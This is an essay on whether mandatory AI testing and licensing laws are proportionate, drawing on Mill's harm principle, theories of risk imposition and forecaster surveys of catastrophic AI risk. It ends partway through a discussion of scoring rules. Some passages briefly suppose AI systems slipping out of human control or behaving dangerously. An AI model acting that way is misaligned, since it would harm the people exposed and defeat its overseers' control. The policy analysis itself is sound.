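# Proportionality in mandatory AI regulation: judging rules against unlikely but catastrophic harm

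## When a liberal state may compel, and what proportionality asks

Proportionality requires that the burden a government places on people fit the danger it is trying to prevent. Courts use it to review legislation, and political philosophers use a version of it to judge when a state may use force at all. In AI regulation, it bears on whether a state may force a company to spend heavily on preventing a disaster that will probably never happen.

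Suppose a legislature fears that a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, could help someone build a biological weapon. It passes a law requiring the developer to spend $20 million and three months on tests before release. Without the tests, the chance of a resulting disaster is one in ten thousand. These figures are invented to illustrate a real problem. The company pays and its customers wait, although almost certainly no disaster would have happened without the tests. But a disaster could kill a great many people who never agreed to run the risk. Someone who defends the law has to explain why protecting those people is worth an expense that will very likely turn out to have prevented nothing.

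### Coercion and the presumption of liberty

The law in this example is coercive. Kiener, in *Coercion*, defines the term as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions, and one of the clearest cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* is the state's enforcement of its laws. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whose 1969 essay shaped the modern debate, worked out how a threat operates. One party credibly announces that a certain action will bring a bad consequence. The action becomes less attractive than leaving it alone, and the other party refrains partly for that reason. A fine for releasing an untested model works this way. Nobody drags the engineers into the laboratory, but the fine changes what it is sensible for the company to do. (On Nozick's account the law does not coerce a company that would have run the same tests anyway, and it costs that company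 little.)

Liberals start from a presumption of liberty, which means that whoever restricts freedom must justify doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liberalism* (1996) finds this idea in the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, for whom "the a priori assumption is in favour of freedom", and in recent writers such as Joel Feinberg and John Rawls. The presumption matters most when neither side can prove its case. If a law requires an AI company to run tests and nobody can show that the tests do any good, the law should be repealed, even if the company cannot prove that they do harm. How much proof the state needs is a harder question, and liberals who share the presumption can disagree about it completely.

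They can also disagree about how much a company's freedom to trade is worth. Mill did not rate it very highly. In *On Liberty*, he called trade "a social act" and placed it within society's jurisdiction. He thought that how far to enforce sanitary precautions on employers, for instance, was a question of liberty only in the weak sense that leaving people alone is better than controlling them, other things being equal. He was more concerned about rules that make a product impossible or difficult to get, and he worried about their effect on the buyer more than on the seller. A follower of Mill would therefore give little weight to a developer's complaint that testing is a nuisance, and more to a hospital's complaint that it cannot obtain the model.

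### The harm principle, and why it has to cover risk

Under Mill's harm principle, only preventing harm to others can overcome the presumption. The state may not use power against a person's will solely for that person's own good.

Harm to others does not always justify coercion either. In *Harm Principles*, Edwards classifies Mill's rule as a necessary but not sufficient condition for coercion. Mill's own example is competition. Whoever wins a competitive examination causes a real loss to those who fail it, and society rightly allows this. By the same reasoning, an AI company that ruins a rival by selling a better product harms the rival but gives the state no grounds to intervene.

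The principle has to cover the risk of harm as well as certain or completed harm. Most drunk drivers get home without hitting anyone. If the state could act only after a collision, it could punish the drivers who crashed but could not forbid drunk driving itself. Hardly any liberal would accept that, and Mill did not. He thought a policeman who is drunk on duty deserves punishment, and he held that a "definite risk of damage" to others takes an act out of the province of liberty. It is unclear whether exposing people to a risk already harms them, but the state can have a reason to prevent the exposure either way.

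Duff and Marshall (2015), in *'Abstract Endangerment', Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, use drink-driving to show that even this account is incomplete. English law makes it an offence to drive while unfit through drink. A driver who does so creates a danger, or at least gambles on creating one, like someone who takes a blind corner on the wrong side of the road. It is also an offence to drive with more than a fixed amount of alcohol in the body, whether or not the driver is fit. A driver who is over the limit but knows from tests that this much alcohol does not impair her endangers nobody, yet she is still guilty of this second offence. Duff and Marshall argue that a principle aimed at harmful or dangerous *conduct* cannot justify convicting her. A principle aimed at *preventing harm* could, since a fixed limit plausibly reduces road deaths even though it catches some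 harmless drivers. They make the same point about gun licences, since an unlicensed owner may be as safe as any licensed one and may know it.

Like the fixed alcohol limit for drivers, a law that requires AI testing applies even to those who pose no danger. Every developer that meets the legal criteria must test its model, including one whose model is harmless and who has good grounds for thinking so. The law can be justified even if that developer is right. A duty to test is easier to justify than the alcohol limit in one respect, because it does not mark anyone as a wrongdoer the way a criminal conviction does.

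The comparison with drunk driving is less favourable to compulsory testing in another respect. Scholars still argue over which of the two principles Mill held. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* favours a generous reading, or at least rejects the claim that Mill let the state interfere only with the immediate cause of a harm. On the stricter reading it discusses, the state may interfere only with conduct that causes harm, though a refined version would let it prohibit some harmless acts if they are of a type that tends to cause harm. Drunk driving has killed many people, while the release of frontier models has no comparable record of catastrophe, so someone who holds the stricter view can accept the alcohol limit and still object to compulsory tests for catastrophic abilities.

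Extending the harm principle to cover risks also makes it easier for the state to abuse its power. Mill thought governments far more likely to abuse their power to prevent crime than their power to punish it, because an official could describe almost any legitimate freedom as making some crime easier. Officials could use this reasoning to restrict the sale of kitchen knives or the teaching of chemistry. If every risk, however slight, gave the state a sufficient reason to coerce, the harm principle would protect no one. Legislators therefore need a way to tell which risks merit coercion, and proportionality provides one.

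### The four questions

The usual proportionality test consists of four questions about a coercive measure. Lord Reed, the president of the United Kingdom's Supreme Court, set out the full legal wording in a lecture at Oxford, *What judges talk about when they talk about proportionality* (Reed, 2026). In plainer terms:

1. Legitimate aim: is the goal important enough to justify limiting someone's rights?
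2. Suitability: does the measure do something towards that goal?
3. Necessity: is it true that no less restrictive measure would achieve the goal equally well?
4. Balancing: is the burden of the measure not excessive for what it achieves?

A town might order everyone with a private swimming pool to fence it so that small children don't drown. Nobody disputes the importance of that aim, but most owners would pay for a fence that saves no one, because nobody would have drowned in their pools anyway. Most AI developers might similarly pay for tests that find nothing.

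A rule requiring only a knee-high fence would fail on suitability, because a toddler can climb over one. A ban on private pools would fail on necessity if a proper fence kept children out just as well. If the town ordered every owner to employ a lifeguard day and night, the lifeguards might save the rare child who gets past a gate, and no cheaper rule would save quite as many. The order would therefore pass on aim, suitability and necessity, but it would fail on balancing, because it would cost far too much for so little extra safety.

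The lifeguard example shows why balancing has to be a separate question. Reed cites the Canadian chief justice Beverley McLachlin for the point that a court which stops at necessity has examined the law only in relation to its purpose, and has not yet fully considered its effects on the people under it.

In Reed's wording, the importance of the goal counts only "to the extent that the measure will contribute to its achievement". When a legislature requires fences to prevent drownings, it may count only the drownings that the fences would prevent. Likewise, if a test would catch one dangerous AI model in ten, the legislature may count at most a tenth of the danger in the test's favor, however severe the danger is.

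Whether a measure passes the necessity test depends on how strictly one reads "equally well". If the smallest loss of protection disqualifies a milder rule, almost any severe measure counts as "necessary", and only balancing can rule it out. Courts tend to be less strict. In Canada, as the Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1* explains, the government must show that no less intrusive means would achieve the objective "in a real and substantial manner". The milder means need not achieve it to exactly the same degree. On that reading, the lifeguards might already fail the necessity test.

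### Where the test comes from

German administrative courts developed the proportionality test in the late nineteenth century to restrain the police, who had wide discretion under statute. Its best-known summary, by the jurist Fritz Fleiner, is that the police must not shoot sparrows with cannons (Galetta, 2021). The idea spread from Germany to the European Union's Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights.

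Canada gave proportionality the structure that many common lawyers now use. The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms of 1982 permits only limits on rights that the government can "demonstrably" justify in a free and democratic society. In *R. v. Oakes* (1986) the Supreme Court of Canada turned that phrase into a sequence of questions. It also gave legal form to the presumption of liberty by putting the burden of proof on whoever defends the limit, normally the government. Governments need cogent evidence, but the Department of Justice Canada notes that reason and logic may suffice where scientific evidence is inconclusive or impossible to obtain. That allowance would matter a good deal for a danger that has not yet occurred. Britain borrowed the Canadian structure in *Bank Mellat* (2013), a case about excluding an Iranian bank from London's financial markets as a precaution against Iran's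 nuclear programme.

EU judges use a more compressed version of the test. They applied it to financial charges on businesses in a 1989 judgment quoted in Max-EuP 2012's *Principle of Proportionality*, and to the prohibition of an economic activity in the Court of Justice's *The Queen/Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte FEDESA and Others* (1990). Such a prohibition must be appropriate and necessary, lawmakers must choose the least onerous of several appropriate measures, and the disadvantages must not be disproportionate to the aims. The Treaty on European Union now contains the principle too. Under the provision, quoted in UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013), the EU may go no further than its treaty goals require, both in what it does and in how it does it.

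How strictly judges apply the proportionality test depends on who made the law. According to *Proportionality in EU Law* (2017), they usually check only whether the EU's own acts are *manifestly* disproportionate, but they normally require member states to use the least restrictive means. Judges would probably apply the more lenient standard to an EU-wide duty on AI developers.

### A doctrine for courts and a standard for argument

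The word "proportionality" has two uses, which debates about regulation often confuse. In court, it is a doctrine about what judges may do to a law they did not make. Reed stresses that judges may not simply substitute their own view for the legislature's. They give the legislature's view weight according to its competence and constitutional role, and they accept that a general rule may be proportionate even if it produces some hard cases. A court that upholds a law as proportionate has therefore found that the legislature was entitled to choose it, without finding that it was a good idea.

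In political theory, proportionality is a moral standard that applies to legislators. Feinberg's version of the harm principle, which Duff and Marshall quote, contains much of this standard. For Feinberg, preventing harm to others is always a good reason for a criminal law, provided that the law would be effective and that no equally effective means is available "at no greater cost to other values". He addressed this principle to anyone deciding whether to have the law, rather than to judges.

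For AI, the moral standard is more useful than the legal test. Canadian courts reach the *Oakes* questions only after finding that a law limits a Charter right, and a company's wish to release a product may not be protected by one. The United States Bill of Rights has no general limitations clause like Canada's. Even where the doctrine applies, the case law gives little guidance on the final balancing, which is the hardest part. The Department of Justice Canada lists only one case, *R. v. K.R.J.*, in which the Supreme Court found that a measure failed at that stage after passing every other part of the test. Reed holds that judging the proportionality of legislation is initially a task for lawmakers. They have to do it whether or not a court later reviews their judgment.

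### Two ways to compel a developer

Mandatory evaluation is a legal duty to test an AI model for dangerous abilities or behaviour and to record or report the result. A licence is official permission that a developer must have to train, release or use a model.

A bare duty to evaluate penalizes a developer for skipping the tests or concealing the results. The developer loses money, time and some secrecy, but still decides whether to release the model. A licensing system penalizes release without permission, so the model stays off the market until an official agrees, and an official who is slow or overcautious can hold back a harmless one. The presumption of liberty still applies to licensing, even though the applicant has to make the case for being allowed to act, because the legislature must justify setting up the system. That justification must be weightier than the one for a duty to test.

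Mill drew a similar line when he discussed the sale of poisons, which people buy for murder but also for innocent and useful purposes. He accepted a compulsory warning label. He also accepted a register in which the seller records the buyer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose, because it would hardly obstruct honest buyers and would make misuse hard to conceal. But he objected to requiring a medical certificate for every purchase, because that would make the article "sometimes impossible, always expensive" to obtain for legitimate uses. Mandatory evaluation resembles the register, while a licence resembles the certificate. Mill did not oppose all licences, however. He approved of allowing only people of good repute to sell alcohol and of withdrawing the licence from disorderly premises.

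If a statute forbids release after a bad test result, or until a regulator has approved the report, its duty to evaluate is in practice close to a licence, whatever the statute calls it.

### Where the test comes under strain

The four questions are particularly hard to answer in two kinds of case. In one, the harm is very unlikely but would be enormous, and the compliance cost is high, including delay and forgone benefits for developers and their customers. A small change in the probability of harm can then reverse the verdict, and nobody knows how to measure that probability. The pool fence didn't raise this problem, because towns can count drownings.

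In the other kind of case, the harm is probable, even routine, but mild, as when a chatbot gives millions of people slightly bad advice. There may be plenty of evidence, and the question is whether harm of this sort merits coercion at all. Mill thought society "can afford to bear" some inconveniences for the sake of freedom. But small harms add up, as in an example Duff and Marshall discuss, where rubbish in a river threatens health only when many people dump it there.

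Someone judging a rule for AI developers can take the proportionality questions in order, with one addition. They first identify the rule's aim by naming the harm, the people it would hurt and the people the rule would compel. They then take the added step of establishing how large the risk is when experts disagree about it. Next they ask whether the rule is suitable and necessary, count its burdens honestly, and weigh those burdens against the risk. The same steps can be applied to the improbable catastrophe and the probable nuisance, and then to the testing duties and licensing schemes that governments have adopted or proposed.

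## Naming the harm and the people who are compelled

The first step fits on one page. The legislator writes down the harm the rule should prevent, who would suffer it, who must obey the rule, and how far it compels them.

For the invented law about biological weapons, the page might read like this. The harm is mass death from a disease that somebody built with a frontier model's help. Nearly everyone alive bears the risk, including billions who have never used the model. The developer pays $20 million to comply, and customers wait three months for the model. The law compels the developer to test the model before release, but suppose it allows release whatever the tests find.

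It matters that most of the people in danger never agreed to the risk. Mill imagined a man about to step onto a bridge that an officer knows to be unsafe. If there is no time for a warning, the officer may seize him, since he does not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge might hold, Mill thought the officer should just warn him, because only the man himself can judge whether crossing is worth the danger. Engineers who knowingly work with a dangerous model have accepted the risk, as the man does if he crosses after a warning, but people who die in an epidemic have not.

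### An aim that almost any rule would serve

"Safe AI" is too broad to state as a rule's purpose. Suppose a bill gives that as its purpose and contains three rules: developers must test their models for help with biological weapons, chatbots must not swear, and every user must show a passport. Each rule makes AI safer in some sense, so each passes the suitability test. Nobody can judge necessity, because they can't tell whether a milder rule would achieve safety equally well until they know what counts as achieving it. In the final balancing, the ban on swearing is then weighed as if it helped prevent an epidemic.

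Once the harm is named as mass death from an engineered disease, the ban on swearing is clearly unjustified. The passport rule is justified only if its defenders can explain how it would hinder someone planning an attack.

Careful drafting alone will not solve the problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists as unresolved how to define criteria for acceptable risk "in ways that are meaningfully tied to harms". A statute that requires only "acceptable risk" leaves whoever enforces it to define those criteria. Official grades of risk can also hide a choice. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) takes up an argument that any notion of risk assumes some view of what is desirable, and applies it to labels such as "unacceptable", "high" and "minimal". Whoever puts chatbots for children in the "high" grade has already decided which harms to children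 count. It is better to write those harms down so that others can dispute them.

An aim can also be too narrow. If the purpose of a law is "to ensure that developers run the tests in Annex 2", the law is necessary by definition. A usable aim is an outcome that could happen with or without the rule.

### The ladder of compulsion

The last entry on the page is how far the rule compels. The main options form a ladder:

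| Rung | What the law demands of the developer | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | To publish or report what it already knows about the model | The developer |
| Self-evaluation | To test the model for certain dangers and record or report the result | The developer |
| Outside evaluation | To let an independent tester examine the model | The developer |
| Licence | To obtain official permission | An official |
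| Ban | To refrain from training, releasing or using such a model at all | The legislature, in advance |

Mandatory evaluation covers both self-evaluation and outside evaluation. The largest increase in strictness is from outside evaluation to a licence, because the developer then no longer decides whether to proceed.

The ladder ranks rules by how much control they take away, which is a poor guide to how much they burden developers. A licence that arrives within a week may be less trouble than six months of outside testing. Cost can also make a rule on a low rung as restrictive as one on a high rung. Mill, writing about taxes on alcohol, remarked that "every increase of cost is a prohibition" to people who cannot afford the new price. A large company can pay for a $20 million evaluation, but requiring one would amount to a ban for a university laboratory, so the page should say which kinds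 of developer the rule covers.

### Whether a risk wrongs anyone when no harm follows

Most of the models that a testing law covers may never hurt anyone. A state that acts to prevent harm may not need to decide whether releasing one of these models untested wrongs anybody, but the question matters for at least one argument for the harm principle. In that argument, which Edwards sketches but does not defend, the state may impose a legal duty only if breaking it would give some other person a grievance. On that view, a law against releasing untested models is justified only if someone other than the developer would have a grievance even when the release causes no harm.

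The simplest complaint would be that the risk was itself a harm. Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, tests this idea on a woman whose housemate plays Russian roulette on her while she sleeps, without the gun firing. The housemate has clearly done something wrong, but Bowen cannot find the harm in it. Perhaps the housemate frustrated her desire not to be at risk. But people generally want to avoid risk because they want to avoid injury, and she was not injured. Similarly, a skier wants snow so that he can ski, and it does him no good if he stays at home. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek holds instead that a risk takes away options, like a trap that closes off a path even for people who never step in it. Bowen replies that a sleeping woman is not choosing between paths, and that playing roulette on a baby, who has no autonomy to lose, would also be wrong.

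Bowen's best argument against counting risk as a harm uses arithmetic. Suppose that an electric shock does 100 units of harm. Ann has a 50 per cent chance of getting the shock, Ben has a 25 per cent chance, and both get it. If risk were a harm in proportion to its probability, Ann would have suffered 150 units and Ben 125, although the same thing happened to both. Claire Finkelstein, who thinks that risk is a harm, replies that the injury absorbs the harm of the risk, so both end up at 100. But then the same shock made Ann worse off by only 50 units and Ben by 75. The argument relies on the intuition that Ann and Ben fared equally badly, which is hard to give up. A company that releases an untested model without incident has therefore probably harmed nobody, and any grievance against it must have another basis.

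McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, proposes that people have a right that others not impose risks of harm on them. One objection is that such a right would forbid nearly everything, since even driving to work endangers pedestrians. McCarthy answers that rights are not absolute. Someone who needs a little of a neighbour's medicine to stay alive may take it while the neighbour is on holiday, but owes compensation afterwards. Similarly, people may impose a risk if enough good comes of it.

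The greater the burden on the person at risk, the more good is needed to justify it. McCarthy measures this burden by multiplying the harm by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of a ten-unit harm is the same burden as a one-in-a-hundred chance of a hundred-unit harm. An ordinary drive needs very little justification, while speeding needs a reason like a critically injured passenger. In normal circumstances, no amount of good would justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation without their consent.

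McCarthy gives a counterexample to the view that only high risks infringe rights. A man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he dumps it in a pond, his one neighbour faces a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people each face a 1 in a million chance. If the threshold for infringing rights lay between those two figures, pouring the chemical into the river would infringe nobody's rights, even though it would kill one person on average.

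An AI catastrophe could resemble the river. Suppose the disaster in the invented example would kill eight million of the world's eight billion people. At a probability of one in ten thousand, each person's chance of dying in it is one in ten million, the figure McCarthy uses for driving past somebody. A right against only high risks would not cover it. But the release would impose that risk on everyone, so the expected toll is 800 deaths. The right McCarthy describes can account for this if the rights of many people add up, though he admits that it is notoriously unclear how they do.

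If McCarthy is right, the state must justify the tests to the developer, who must also justify the risk to everyone else.

Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, objects that McCarthy's view makes rights too easy to override. Making toast carries a minute chance of starting a fire that kills the neighbour, so on this view it infringes the neighbour's rights, and wanting toast is enough to justify the infringement. Smith also asks why making toast is so different from a diluted form of Russian roulette, in which a man picks one revolver from a huge set that contains a single bullet and fires it at his neighbour. With enough revolvers, the game is less likely to kill than making toast, but it is still outrageous. McCarthy attributes the difference to intention. Smith therefore imagines a man with a broken toaster who plays the game only because someone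 has offered him toast in return. He has no wish to endanger his neighbour, but his conduct is hardly any better.

Smith asks whether the harm would need a special explanation. The neighbour's death would not, because the bullet has to be in some chamber. If making toast burns down the house next door, people will ask about the wiring and why nobody put out the fire. Smith calls an outcome abnormal to the extent that it needs such an explanation, and argues that people have a right against acts that could injure them without anything very abnormal happening. He regards both normalcy and probability as legitimate ways to think about risk.

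This account would treat AI accidents and misuse differently. If training sometimes produces a model that behaves dangerously, and nobody can tell which one, a disaster might need no more explanation than the bullet. A terrorist's success would need much more explanation if he had to defeat the model's safeguards, obtain materials and evade the police. Smith reaches a similar result by imagining a high fence along the river. The chance that somebody downstream dies can stay above 60 per cent, but anyone who dies must first have climbed the fence. The polluter may then infringe nobody's rights, and he is not fully responsible for the death.

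That view is sensible about blame, but it is poor guidance for a legislator. If the river will probably kill somebody, the state has a good reason to control dumping whether or not the polluter infringes a right. Smith himself suggests that those who always think the river worse should stop trying to derive that verdict from a right against risk alone. The view is also harder to apply to AI, because people often do not know which outcomes of a release would be normal, and the tests are partly meant to find that out. A testing law is therefore better justified by the deaths it may prevent, with the right against risk as a supporting argument.

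### Forbidding a risky activity and paying for it

Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), could not say how likely an act must be to violate someone's rights before the risk itself counts as a violation. He instead considered three responses to a risky act. People can forbid it, permit it if the person compensates anyone who gets hurt, or permit it if he compensates everyone he puts at risk. Compensating only the injured is much easier than the enormously cumbersome task of compensating everyone at risk, but it fails when the person cannot afford it. No AI company could compensate the families of eight million people, so a legislator who fears a catastrophe cannot simply let developers take the risk and compensate victims afterward.

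Forbidding an activity also burdens people who would never have hurt anyone. Nozick's example is an epileptic who might drive all his life without an accident. If the law forbids him to drive, he has to pay for taxis so that other people can feel safer. Under Nozick's principle of compensation, the people who gain that safety must compensate him for the disadvantage they impose on him. If the extra safety is worth less to them than the compensation, they will not be willing to pay and should let him drive.

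However, the public would probably not owe an AI developer its $20 million. Nozick concludes that neighbours who forbid a manufacturer's efficient but dangerous process owe him nothing. The manufacturer loses his most profitable option but has others, whereas almost everyone drives and can hardly manage without it. A biologist might have a better claim if a rule barred her from using AI models in her research and she had no other way to earn a living, since Nozick was inclined to extend his principle to such cases.

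The strength of her claim is hard to judge because Nozick admitted that he had no theory of what counts as a disadvantage. Handfield, in *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance*, infers from the rest of Nozick's argument that the standard must be objective, so someone who especially loved the forbidden activity is owed nothing extra. The principle also belongs to a larger argument for a minimal state, and Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, contends that this argument fails at every step. Nozick did not derive the principle from anything deeper, so without the larger argument it has little support except the intuitive appeal of cases like the epileptic's. That appeal is real, though, and a government could respond by paying for small developers' tests.

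### When somebody else does the harm

In the biological weapon example, the killer is not the developer but a stranger who used the model, perhaps after lying about what he wanted it for. If the state may stop only conduct that causes harm, it can plainly punish the stranger, but it is less clear that it can compel the developer to test the model. If the state may act more generally to prevent harm, it can require testing as long as testing makes the attack less likely.

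*J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* collects passages in which Mill would let the state act against people other than the one who directly does the harm. He thought it might punish someone who instigates the killing of a tyrant, if an overt act follows and is probably connected to the instigation. In a letter of 1868 he wanted stronger action against receivers of stolen goods, because there could be no professional thieves without them. He would also compel people to testify in court, although a silent witness does not cause harm in any ordinary sense. A middle position lets the state interfere with anyone in the sequence of events leading to the harm, including a developer whose model gave an attacker the instructions he lacked.

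A developer, however, is more like Mill's seller of poisons than like these people. A receiver of stolen goods typically knows where they came from, and an instigator wants the killing to happen, but a developer sells something useful to millions of customers and hopes that none of them will misuse it.

Mill's rules for poisons required a label and a register, but not a medical certificate for every purchase. If people bought poisons only to commit murder, he argued, the state could rightly ban them. But some buyers are honest and any restriction falls on them too, so the task is to find one that hinders murderers much more than everyone else. He thought the label infringed nobody's liberty because a buyer "cannot wish not to know" that the substance is poisonous. He modelled the register on what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham had called "preappointed evidence". The law already required signatures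 and witnesses for a contract to provide proof in case of a later dispute, and the seller's records would serve the same purpose. If a buyer had no prescription, the law might also require a third person to be present.

The register of arsenic sales doesn't stop a murderer from buying the poison, but it makes him easier to catch. That may well deter someone who hopes to live and profit from the murder. It is less likely to deter an attacker who expects to die, and after an epidemic a conviction would repair very little. A developer can keep a similar record of what users ask if it runs the model on its own computers, but not if it publishes the model for anyone to download. There is therefore a case for stricter rules against catastrophic misuse than Mill's register for arsenic, though not necessarily for requiring a licence.

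Mill could also assume that the seller knew which of his goods were poisonous. An AI developer may not know whether its model is dangerous, and so may not know what warning to give. A duty to evaluate requires the developer to find out, much as a rule might require a chemist who invents a compound to check whether it is poisonous before selling it. The chemist checks once, so honest customers do not have to prove anything each time they buy. Licensing a model also spares customers the repeated proof that Mill's certificate would require, but an official who refuses a licence denies the model to all of them at once.

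Mill also thought that because sellers of alcohol profit from drunkenness, the state could impose restrictions on them that would otherwise infringe liberty. This reason for regulation fits the mild harms of AI better than the catastrophic ones, because an AI company may gain from customers who cannot stop talking to a chatbot but gains nothing from an epidemic.

A duty to test does not make the developer guilty of what an attacker later does with the model. If the legislature also wants developers to pay for any resulting deaths, it needs to justify that additional burden separately.

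## Establishing the risk when experts disagree about it

The legislator's page lists a harm, the people in danger and the people who must obey, but not yet a probability. In the invented case, the one-in-ten-thousand chance of disaster without the tests was made up for the example. A real legislator has to ask somebody for an estimate, and two well-informed people may give her answers that differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

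The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would tell her to ignore both answers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that nobody has good grounds for any particular estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, and that a government should not restrict people's freedom based on an estimate it cannot explain to the public. A legislator could accept their claim about the evidence and still reject their claim about freedom.

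### Three ways to reach a probability

An inductive estimate comes from counting past cases. A car insurer looks up how often similar drivers have crashed, and those drivers are the "reference class". Choosing the class always takes some judgement, since the insurer could compare a driver with others of her age or others in her city. For car accidents, the choice may change the estimate by about a fifth, which insurers can tolerate. For human extinction by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with many deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody can learn from any of these whether engineers will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

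A deductive estimate comes from a trusted model of how the world works. Astronomers can credibly estimate the probability of an asteroid destroying civilisation, although this has never happened. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, and data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable model for AI. Some researchers have tried to predict when AI will match people by guessing how many computations a human brain performs, but even a correct guess would not show whether people could control such an AI.

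Without a reference class or a model, a forecaster can offer only a subjective estimate, a number that expresses her own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call such numbers guesses. They point out that if they said there was an 80 per cent chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would believe them without asking for evidence.

Their case is strongest for extinction. A legislator worried about a biological attack that kills eight million people has more evidence, including past epidemics, past attempts to make such weapons, and experiments on how much a model helps a novice. She still has to guess how many people would try it and how many would succeed, but that guess is more constrained than one about superintelligence.

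### What the forecasters have answered

In 2022, 169 people spent months forecasting various threats to humanity and trying to change one another's minds in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on the threats, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with unusually good records at predicting events such as elections and wars. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. The AI experts also disagreed among themselves, with a quarter giving 0.25 per cent or less and a quarter giving 12 per cent or more.

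The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a second attempt, in 2023, to narrow the disagreement through argument. Eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics took part, but their estimates barely moved closer. At the end, the worried group put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent.

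The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's short-range questions that now have answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. For example, they gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone who must use these estimates should prefer the superforecasters'. It doesn't show that the experts are right about extinction, however. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and people who forecast the near future well were no more or less worried about the end of the century than people who forecast it badly.

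Several newer studies have asked different people different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the answers that a standing panel of experts gave in May and June 2026. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports what 272 experts said about 24 kinds of risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the results of a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers answered a question about extinction or a similarly bad outcome.

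| Who answered | Outcome caused by AI | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | Human extinction | 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is slow | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | Median 2% |
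| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | Median 10% |
| MIT's experts | More than a million deaths, $100 billion in damage, or comparable harm | 2030 | Mean of at least 10% for each of 18 kinds of risk |

The MIT and 2026 panel estimates in this table are not directly comparable because they define catastrophe differently. For MIT, $100 billion in damage was enough, while the panel's definition required about 800 million deaths. This difference helps make the experts MIT consulted seem far more alarmed than the panel, whose median for 2030 was 1 per cent even with rapid progress. The panel was pessimistic about smaller disasters too. Its median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050.

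The panel's own risk estimate for 2100 depends on how fast AI improves. With slow progress, AI remains a capable assistant, and with rapid progress it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. If a legislator thought these were the only possible futures and equally likely, the panel's median estimates for the two would imply a risk of roughly 6 per cent. If she gave rapid progress a 90 per cent chance, they would imply about 9 per cent. People who have repeatedly underestimated AI progress should probably lean towards the higher figure.

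Survey results also depend on who answers. Before the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the median guest chose a range of 40 to 60 per cent, but people who choose to attend an event about human extinction are not a random sample. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect a milder form of this selection bias among AI researchers, who often chose their field because they thought AI would change the world, and among forecasters, many of whom belong to communities that worry about existential risk.

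### Experts who deny that the risk is low

Some people who work closely with the technology would dispute that an AI catastrophe is improbable. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade above 10 per cent, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, another prominent safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Two months earlier, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of a "real risk" that AI will improve faster than people can understand or control it.

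*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known figures' estimates of the probability of "doom", which run from 10 per cent to 99.9 per cent. It warns that many of them give no time frame and that they define "doom" differently, with meanings that can range from extinction to a permanent loss of power. Averaging them would therefore be meaningless. But a legislator should know that if she treats the risk as tiny by definition, she is siding with one group of experts against another.

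### Why a good record proves so little

Normally people can trust a forecaster without understanding her reasoning, because they can check how often she has been right. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that this check fails for very rare events.

Forecaster F always gives the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does too, unless it is below 1 per cent, in which case she says 1 per cent. If the true chance is one in a million, G overstates it by a factor of ten thousand. The events they forecast have true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. How many forecasts would it take to be 95 per cent sure that F outscores G?

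The size of the penalty for misjudging a rare event depends on the scoring rule. Under the Brier score, the penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the true chance is one in a thousand and the event does not happen. Forecaster F, who said 0.1 per cent, receives a penalty of 0.000001, and forecaster G, who said 1 per cent, receives 0.0001. If both forecast 50 per cent for an event with an even chance, each receives 0.25. The logarithmic score uses the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and it penalises overconfidence more harshly.

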